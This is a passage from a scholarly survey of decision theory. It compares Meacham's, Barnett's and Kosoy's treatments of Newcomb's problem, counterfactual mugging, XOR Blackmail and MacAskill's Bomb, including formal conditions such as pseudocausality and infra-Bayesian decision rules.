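Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which Barnett compares with his own, goes back further. Meacham thinks it regrettable if an agent acts differently from how she would have bound herself to act, given the chance. He therefore has her choose a comprehensive strategy π, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could ever face, and judge it by initial credences, meaning those she ought to have if she had no evidence whatsoever. She may be unsure what those are. If ICr₁, ICr₂ and so on are the candidates, and Cr(ICrᵢ) is her credence in the i-th, a strategy is worth:

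Σᵢ Cr(ICrᵢ) × Σₒ ICrᵢ(o : π) × U(o)

The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes o and gives the strategy's expected utility according to one candidate. Meacham deliberately leaves the colon ambiguous so that evidential theorists can read it as conditioning and causal theorists can read it as intervening. Barnett prefers the causal reading, as he does for his own theory.

Barnett complains that Meacham says little about why initial credences should guide a choice made now. He repeats Preston Greene's objection that someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem or cooperates with her twin is reasoning from an earlier time, when her policy could still influence the prediction, and need not reason from different evidence. An agent can suppose that she had a different policy all along while keeping everything she now believes, such as how predictors work and what money is worth to her. If she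 discarded that evidence, she would lose facts that matter to the choice.

For Newcomb's problem this is right, since the agent hasn't seen anything she would need to forget. But the objection also counts against Barnett once he tells her to ignore the coin. The time at which she chooses her policy doesn't make heads possible again, so she can treat it as possible only by setting evidence aside, as Meacham's agent does. In principle, Barnett's agent sets aside less, because she keeps the evidence from before her policy node. For a person, however, that node is a collection of neurons, and she learned almost everything she knows after they formed, so she would have to set almost all of it aside.

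### The Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent who chooses updatelessly loses far more than $5. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if the simulation took Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

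CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's function had output "Left", the simulation would also have taken Left, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each option will get her, she should take the option with the highest payoff. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory, and thinks FDT's advice here is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

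Barnett's version of policy-based CDT also has her take Left, since she found the note and the bomb after her policy node came into existence. She still takes Left under the narrower rule that has the agent refuse the psychologist, because her policy influenced whether the predictor planted a bomb.

Demski defends taking Left by also counting the branches where the agent finds no bomb. If she values her life at V dollars, then before she looks, a policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of V/10²⁴ dollars, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is better unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. He says an agent who complains when she finds the bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet that wins on all but one of a trillion trillion outcomes, then calls it irrational after losing. He also holds that a decision problem should come with a reliable way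 of putting agents into it. That method also determines the odds, and by those odds people who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb.

The gambler's position is slightly different, though, because he has nothing left to decide once the dice have landed, while the agent who sees the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. Demski can reply that if she were disposed to pay, she would never have had such good odds. MacAskill can accept that and still question whether those odds matter to an agent who is about to burn.

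Like the causal theorists who defend two-boxing, he proposes to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. He could then say that it is best to be someone who would take Left, but that anyone who actually sees the bomb should take Right. Demski agrees that such distinctions are possible, but thinks that the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should contain the best acts. The two agree about the consequences of every act and policy, but disagree about which of them to call "rational".

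Another commenter points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it presumably took Left, and the agent sees a bomb only because the predictor made a mistake. Her choice on seeing the bomb then had no influence on the prediction, so UDT agrees that she should take Right. If the simulation also saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. An agent who cares only about herself would still take Right, because she loses nothing if she is the simulation and saves her life if she is real. The commenter concedes that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because a UDT agent's utility function is defined over possible histories of the world and can't identify one of the people in them as "me".

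### Which earlier beliefs?

Even someone willing to take Left needs to know which earlier beliefs to judge policies by. A thought experiment supplies them by stipulating a fair coin or a rate of error, and the reader naturally takes the standpoint of someone who knows those figures and nothing about the result. Outside a thought experiment, an agent could use her beliefs from this morning, those from her childhood, or Meacham's state of no evidence, and these favor different policies. Her childhood beliefs may have been foolish, and she has little reason to let them govern what she does now.

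If the agent evaluates policies from an early enough point, she must also consider possibilities that she has since ruled out. Suppose she initially thinks she might meet either the predictor in counterfactual mugging, who rewards people who would pay, or another predictor, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would refuse the first one's request. Let m and n be her initial credences that she will meet the first and the second, respectively. A policy of paying is worth m × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth n × $10,000, so she should refuse if n is more than about half of m. When the first predictor asks her for $100, she knows which of them exists, but under updateless choice she can't use that knowledge to choose her policy, so her decision depends on how likely each predictor seemed before she had any evidence about either.

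The right standpoint may also be one that nobody has ever occupied. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. The agent may have learned that digit years before she heard of the predictor, in which case she never knew about the offer without also knowing the digit. To find a policy of paying attractive, she would have to combine her current knowledge of the predictor with her earlier ignorance of the digit. Barnett's rule, which relies on the date of her policy node, does not tell her how to do that.

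## Which joint distributions can each theory use?

An agent who combines her present knowledge of the predictor with her earlier ignorance of the digit uses probabilities that never described her beliefs at any one time. Like most of the disagreements so far, this one concerns the probabilities that go into an expected-utility formula more than the formula itself. If each side could use whatever probabilities it liked, the theories would no longer differ. A causal theorist could copy the EDT agent's probabilities for Newcomb's problem, call them the results of an intervention, and take one box.

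*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* calls the constraint on this freedom a "supposition rule". Given a model of the situation and a candidate act or policy, the rule determines what the agent supposes to be different, what she holds fixed and what may vary.

At a 2025 conference on agent foundations, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, presented a formalism that makes the comparison exact. It describes most of the theories by the distributions they permit, without causal graphs. The symbols below are reconstructed from the wording of her definitions.

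### One distribution for each policy

An outcome is a complete course of events, including everything the agent does. It is compatible with a policy π if she never departs from π in it, and C(π) is the set of all such outcomes. An outcome in which a choice never comes up is compatible with every policy about that choice. In counterfactual mugging, for example, "heads and no prize" is compatible both with paying on tails and with refusing, because nobody asks her for money on heads.

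An FDT agent has a distribution P_π for each policy π, and P_π gives all its probability to outcomes in C(π). She then follows this rule:

FDT: choose the policy π with the highest expected utility under P_π

The only requirement on P_π is that when the agent supposes that she follows policy π, she must be certain that she acts on it. Kosoy uses FDT's choices as the standard for judging the other theories, but she says it is unclear how to define the distributions P_π rigorously.

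One joint distribution can supply the whole family of distributions P_π. If the agent has credence b(π) that she follows policy π, then b(π) × P_π(x) is the joint probability of π and outcome x, and conditioning on π recovers P_π. But this works only where b(π) is above zero. If an agent is certain which policy she follows, her joint distribution contains no information about outcomes under the others, so an FDT agent must then get those distributions from another source.

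### Which families are formally causal?

CDT has the same rule in this formalism, but the family must be formally causal:

P_π(A) = P_π′(A) for every event A that lies within both C(π) and C(π′)

Policies can then differ in what they lead to only where they lead the agent to act differently. To see why this suits CDT, suppose that her policy affects the world only through her acts. Let her take act a₁, observe o₁, take act a₂, and so on. The probability of the whole history is:

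P(o₁ | a₁) × P(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

Her policy does not appear in any of these factors, so any two policies that produce the same acts in this history give it the same probability. This fails if a predictor responds to what she would have done in another history.

| Problem | An outcome compatible with both policies | Its probability under each | Formally causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | none | | Yes |
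| Twin prisoner's dilemma | none | | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | heads and prize | 1/2 if she would pay, 0 if she would refuse | No |
| XOR Blackmail | termites and no letter | 0.01 if she would pay, 0 if she would refuse | No |
| Transparent Newcomb, 99% accurate | second box empty | 0.01 if she would leave the $1,000, 0.99 if she would take it | No |

In XOR Blackmail, the predictor's letter comes if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner would pay the $1,000 on receiving it. If the chance of termites is 1%, the possible results are:

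| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

On average, a policy of paying costs her $10,990 and a policy of refusing costs $10,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If she has termites and receives no letter, she has nothing to respond to, so her behavior fits both policies. But this outcome can happen only if she would pay if she received a letter.

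Newcomb's problem satisfies the condition trivially. Every outcome includes the agent taking one box or both, so no outcome is compatible with both policies, and the condition has nothing to compare. The smoking lesion problem satisfies it in the same way, whatever probabilities anyone assigns. A family that gives cancer probability 0.99 if she smokes and 0.01 if she refrains is formally causal, and so is a family that makes cancer equally likely either way. The condition only excludes dependence on what the agent would do in situations that don't arise, so it doesn't test whether her actual act causes cancer or is a symptom of the lesion.

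### Translating an FDT problem into a CDT problem

The causal theorist's Newcomb problem must therefore differ from the FDT agent's in some other way. Kosoy's translation uses a kernel K and the agent's belief b about her own policy. The kernel assigns a distribution over outcomes, K(f, c), to each pair of a factual policy f, which she really follows, and a counterfactual policy c, which she is evaluating. K(f, c) is the distribution if her policy is really f but she acts on c.

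The kernel has to meet two requirements. If c is the policy she really follows, it must agree with FDT, so K(π, π) = P_π. And for each fixed f, the distributions K(f, c) must form a formally causal family. Averaging over her uncertainty about herself then gives the distribution CDT uses for c:

Q_c = Σ_f b(f) × K(f, c)

In the usual causal reading of Newcomb's problem, the prediction follows f and the act follows c. If b is the agent's credence that she is a one-boxer, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b), whichever policy she evaluates. This is the credence q from the earlier calculations, now derived from her beliefs about herself. It equals 0.5 when b = 1/2.

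The same reading of XOR Blackmail makes the letter follow f and her response follow c. In counterfactual mugging, the prize follows f and the payment follows c. With b = 1/2 for each policy, the values are:

| Problem and policy | Value under FDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| XOR Blackmail: pay | −$10,990 | −$10,500 |
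| XOR Blackmail: refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | $4,950 | $2,450 |
| Counterfactual mugging: refuse | $0 | $2,500 |

So the formal causality of the original problem doesn't predict whether the theories agree. They disagree on Newcomb's problem under the usual kernel, although the problem has formal causality. XOR Blackmail lacks formal causality, but the theories agree on it because CDT treats paying as a loss of $1,000 with no effect on the termites.

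Kosoy proves (Proposition 1) that CDT and FDT choose alike if the FDT problem is formally causal and the kernel ignores the factual policy, so that K(f, c) = P_c. The proof is that Q_c is then an average of copies of P_c, so it equals P_c whatever the agent believes about herself.

Kosoy does not discuss Barnett's policy-based CDT, but in Newcomb's problem it appears to amount to choosing this kernel. When Barnett's agent intervenes on her policy node, the prediction depends on the policy she supposes rather than the one she actually has. If this inference is right, Joyce and Barnett disagree about which of two kernels to use, and both kernels satisfy every formal requirement. Joyce's choice rests on the view that the agent can no longer affect the policy the predictor examined, which cannot be tested within the formalism.

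The match no longer holds when the agent observes something relevant before she chooses. In counterfactual mugging, a kernel with K(f, c) = P_c would break the second requirement, because "heads and prize" would have probability 1/2 for one value of c and 0 for the other. Barnett's agent, who sets aside her observation of the coin, uses exactly these probabilities, even though every arrow in Barnett's graph is physical.

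Formal causality is therefore narrower than causation. It requires the policy to influence the world only through acts the agent performs, but a predictor who reads source code can also respond to instructions the agent never carries out. Barnett could fairly answer that this condition describes a causal theory of acts, which he rejects.

A causal theorist who accepts the condition and still wants to take one box can choose the kernel that ignores her factual policy in the opaque problem, without also having to pay in counterfactual mugging or take only one box when the boxes are transparent. This position is principled because it matches the verdicts of the policy-based theory that updates on observations.

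They follow because, in a formally causal family, outcomes in which a choice never comes up have the same probability under every policy about that choice. These outcomes therefore add the same amount to expected utility under every policy, and the choice is equally likely to come up under each. With only one such choice, the policy that is best in advance includes the act that is best given what she sees, so updateless choice makes no difference.

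### What evidential decision theory needs

An EDT agent starts from one joint distribution and conditions on the policy she is evaluating and on having reached the decision. According to Kosoy's Proposition 2, EDT agrees with FDT in formally causal problems of this form. The two theories disagree in XOR Blackmail, which is not formally causal, because the EDT agent also conditions on the letter's arrival and therefore pays.

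Conditioning also requires a positive probability of facing the decision under each policy. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full never sees them full. An EDT agent who does see them full therefore cannot condition on taking both.

The formalism also requires the EDT agent to know which decision she is facing. The driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem doesn't know this. He wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. The problem is formally causal, yet an EDT agent needs a theory of self-locating beliefs before she can conditionalize at an exit. CDT agrees with FDT here if each intervention must set the driver's behavior to the same rule at both exits.

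### Weaker conditions

Counterfactual mugging and the transparent boxes both fail to be formally causal, but perfect prediction makes only the transparent problem depend on behavior that will certainly never occur. Kosoy's condition of pseudocausality captures the difference. For problems with finitely many outcomes, it says:

If every outcome that P_π gives a positive probability lies in C(π′), then P_π = P_π′

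Suppose that someone who follows π will certainly never do anything that π′ forbids. The two policies then differ only in situations she never faces, and the condition requires them to lead to the same distribution. Every formally causal problem meets this condition. All of P_π's probability lies on outcomes that the two policies share, and formal causality gives those outcomes the same probabilities under P_π′. These probabilities add up to 1, so the two distributions are the same.

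Counterfactual mugging passes because the agent has an even chance of being asked to pay under either policy. XOR Blackmail passes because an agent sometimes has to act on her policy, whether it is to pay or to refuse. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor fails. An agent who would take both boxes if the second were full always finds it empty, so her actions never conflict with a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the second box is full. Yet that policy would have led to a full box.

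A problem is stable if it has a best policy π* such that any policy that always leads to outcomes in C(π*) is also a best policy. Unlike pseudocausality, stability depends on the payoffs. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, because in a pseudocausal problem any policy whose outcomes all lie in C(π*) has the same distribution as π* and is therefore equally good. Kosoy has the implication backwards when she writes that every stable problem is pseudocausal.

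Her own example refutes the converse. In it, the predictor leaves the second transparent box empty if and only if he predicts that the agent would take both boxes if they found it empty. Anyone who finds the box full takes both.

- An agent who would take only the empty box always finds it full and leaves with $1,001,000.
- An agent who would take both always finds it empty and leaves with $1,000.

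The luckier agent never does anything the other policy forbids, but the policies have different distributions, so the problem is not pseudocausal. The problem is still stable because the inferior policy always leads to an act that the best policy forbids.

| Problem | Formally causal | Pseudocausal | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, XOR Blackmail | No | Yes | Yes |
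| Transparent boxes, perfect prediction of the response to an empty box | No | No | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, perfect prediction of the response to a full box | No | No | No |
| The same, but the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |

Kosoy defends pseudocausality as a natural requirement. An agent is never absolutely certain what problem she faces, so if she sees something that had probability zero, she should conclude that she has misunderstood the problem. This is a good reason not to worry about perfect predictors, but it doesn't help with MacAskill's Bomb, where the predictor's error rate of one in a trillion trillion is enough to make the problem pseudocausal.

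### Using the family without its labels

An FDT agent needs to know which distribution goes with which policy. Disambiguative decision theory (DDT), Kosoy's own proposal, removes this matching and gives the agent the distributions as a single set. DDT comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose beliefs don't fit one probability distribution. As Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), infra-Bayesianism starts with an agent that has a convex set of distributions and chooses as though an adversary will pick whichever one is worst for the agent.

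DDT adds a way of discarding contradictions. The agent measures each outcome by its loss, which is never negative, and evaluates a policy π as follows:

1. She takes each distribution in the set and deletes the outcomes that are incompatible with π.
2. She does not rescale the probabilities that remain, so they may add up to less than 1.
3. She adds up the remaining probabilities multiplied by their losses. Deleted outcomes contribute nothing.
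4. She gives π the highest total that any distribution in the set produces.

She then chooses the policy π with the lowest score, where the score is the largest value of E[L × 1_C(π)] over the distributions P_π′. Here L is the loss, and 1_C(π) is 1 for outcomes compatible with π and 0 for the rest.

If we measure losses in counterfactual mugging relative to the $10,000 prize, receiving nothing is a loss of $10,000 and paying $100 is a loss of $10,100.

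| Policy she evaluates | Total from P_pay | Total from P_refuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,050 | $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

She pays. An adversary who wants to hurt someone who would pay gains nothing by treating her as someone who would refuse, because half of that distribution is then contradictory and gets deleted. This deletion serves the same purpose as the missing labels. In XOR Blackmail, paying scores a loss of $10,990 and refusing a loss of $10,000, so she refuses. In the Bomb, paying $100 scores a loss of about $100, while taking Left scores a loss of the value of her life divided by 10²⁴, so she takes Left, as an FDT agent does.

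Kosoy's Proposition 3 states that DDT and FDT agree whenever the problem is formally causal. In such a problem, the part of any other distribution that remains after the deletions is also part of P_π. Its total loss can't exceed the full loss under P_π, so P_π determines the score.

Outside formally causal problems, agreement may require repeated rounds. One example is a version of the transparent boxes problem in which the predictor always fills the second box for people who would leave the $1,000, and mistakenly fills it for 1% of those who would take both. If losses are measured from $1,001,000, a policy of taking both scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 in a single round. A policy of leaving the $1,000 really loses only $1,000, but it gets the same score because the adversary can treat the agent as someone who would take both. The box is then usually empty, and nothing the agent does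 contradicts the adversary's assumption.

Over several rounds, the 1% chance of a full box builds up. Each time it happens, she leaves the $1,000 and contradicts the adversary's choice. Let her loss be the average per round:

| Rounds | Score for leaving the $1,000 | Score for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 2 | $980,100 | $990,000 |
| 100 | about $366,000 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 | about $37,000 | $990,000 |

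Kosoy's Theorem 4 generalizes this by showing that DDT and FDT agree on any stable problem that is repeated enough times. She considers this a modest requirement, since learning needs repetition anyway. It may seem less modest to someone who faces the transparent boxes only once, because DDT then gives her no reason to leave the money.

Unlike the other theories, DDT can change its recommendation when a constant is added to every loss, because deleted outcomes still count as zero. If every outcome above cost a further $1,000,000, leaving the $1,000 would score $1,980,000 in a single round and taking both would score $1,990,000, which breaks the tie. Kosoy describes an idealized version that takes the constant to infinity. In stable problems, it makes the same choices as FDT without needing repeated rounds. But it treats a contradiction of minute probability differently from one of probability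 zero, and an agent cannot distinguish the two cases with any amount of data. Kosoy therefore doubts that this version is compatible with learning.

### A correction about causal decision theory

Judging DDT by its agreement with FDT is awkward if nobody can say what FDT's distributions mean. Kosoy therefore offers another test, for situations where the agent can bind herself in advance to a policy. A theory is precommitment-stable in such a situation if at least one of the policies it ranks best doesn't use this option. EDT passes in formally causal games with this option but fails in XOR Blackmail, where its only best policy is to bind oneself to refuse. CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends binding oneself to take one box. The idealized version of DDT passes in every pseudocausal game.

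Kosoy later withdrew her first account of how CDT does on this test. She had described CDT problems with the kernel K(f, c), where the factual policy f is the one the agent actually follows and c is the one the agent considers. This makes sense when translating an FDT problem, because the translator has to decide what happens to the prediction when the agent considers a policy it doesn't follow. In a problem stated in causal terms from the start, it is unclear what f refers to.

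Her replacement uses an ordinary causal graph. The do operator sets each decision to the act under consideration, unless the decision never comes up. CDT is then precommitment-stable if the commitment directly influences only the decisions it binds. Newcomb's problem fails this condition because the commitment also influences the prediction.

The correction affects how much the translation can prove. A causal theorist starts with a graph and gets her distributions from it, rather than starting with FDT's family and looking for an acceptable kernel. Proposition 1 gives the conditions under which her distributions match the FDT agent's, but she would need some other reason to draw a graph that makes them match.

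### Can an agent learn logical interventions?

For physical causation, that reason can come from experiments. Suppose a predictor knows the fraction p of rounds in which a learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p, but cannot foresee the choice in any particular round. Taking one box then earns p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more. A learner who compares the two acts will find taking both better at every value of p. She will take both more and more often, until p is close to zero and she earns about $1,000 a round.

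*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a general result of this kind, which Bell and colleagues proved in 2021. When payoffs depend on an agent's policy, an agent that learns a value for each act can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and it may never settle on the best one.

A learner who kept p constant for a month at a time and then compared the months would reach the opposite conclusion. Her average income per round is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when she always takes one box. She gets the distributions that CDT uses by varying her acts, and those that policy-based CDT uses by varying her policy. Both are physical experiments with correct results.

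FDT's logical arrows need a third kind of experiment, which is hard to specify. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. We can measure a function's output by running a program that computes it, but we have no way to make the same function give a different output.

*Operationalizing FDT* instead proposes inferring the arrows from the agent's uncertainty. An agent with limited time to think has to act before she has worked out every mathematical fact that matters to her, so she needs a model that assigns joint probabilities to logical facts. Causal graphs describe which variables are independent once others are known. The proposed method checks the joint distribution for these independences and builds a logical graph from them, without any experiment.

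Such a method would at least give the agent something to calculate, but a joint distribution usually fits several graphs. Let F be her function's output, S the output of the predictor's simulation and A her act, and suppose that S and A are independent once F is known. Two graphs that fit are:

- Arrows run from F to S and from F to A. Intervening on F changes the simulation, so she should take one box.
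- An arrow runs from S to F and another from F to A. Intervening on F leaves the simulation alone, so she should take both.

The order of physical events in time often settles which way an arrow points, but mathematical facts have no order in time. Perfect copies make the direction even harder to settle. If F, S and A always have the same value, knowing one of them is enough to know the other two, and every chain connecting them fits the joint distribution equally well. The proposal needs a further principle that makes F the source, and that principle would contain most of what FDT assumes about copies.

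Schwarz's alternative is to suppose that one is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. This would make more data relevant, because agents of various kinds exist and anybody can record how predictors treat them. However, the same records would also show how often each kind of agent has the lesion, so someone making a choice could not use them to determine which correlations to rely on.

DDT requires less of the learner, because she doesn't need to find out what would have happened under another policy. She can entertain the hypothesis that a perfect predictor has foreseen some policy and that acting against the prediction is impossible. Her own record can refute this hypothesis if it shows that she took both boxes and found a full box. If the hypothesis is true and she gives it some credence from the start, she has to end up taking one box to do nearly as well as the hypothesis allows.

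*New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announces mathematical bounds on how far infra-Bayesian learners fall short of the best policy. The 2026 paper on reinforcement learning implements an infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated gambles and Newcomb-like problems. A "world model" specifies the agent's type of environment, so the designers supply the possibility of a predictor rather than the agent learning it from data.

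A learner who merely follows her inclinations cannot tell a lesion from a predictor, but she can once she acts on what she has learned. If she always takes one box, a predictor who simulates her keeps filling it. Refraining from smoking every time, however, does not make the lesion any less common. Cancer still occurs, so she has to give up the hypothesis that refraining prevents it.

Barnett's two students happen to write the same algorithm. If their programs learn by playing each other repeatedly and get matching results, they will change their policies in step, and neither will record a round in which the other chose differently. Each program's data will therefore favor cooperating, as FDT recommends. But if an experimenter altered one program from outside, the other would not change, so the experimenter would draw no causal arrow between them.
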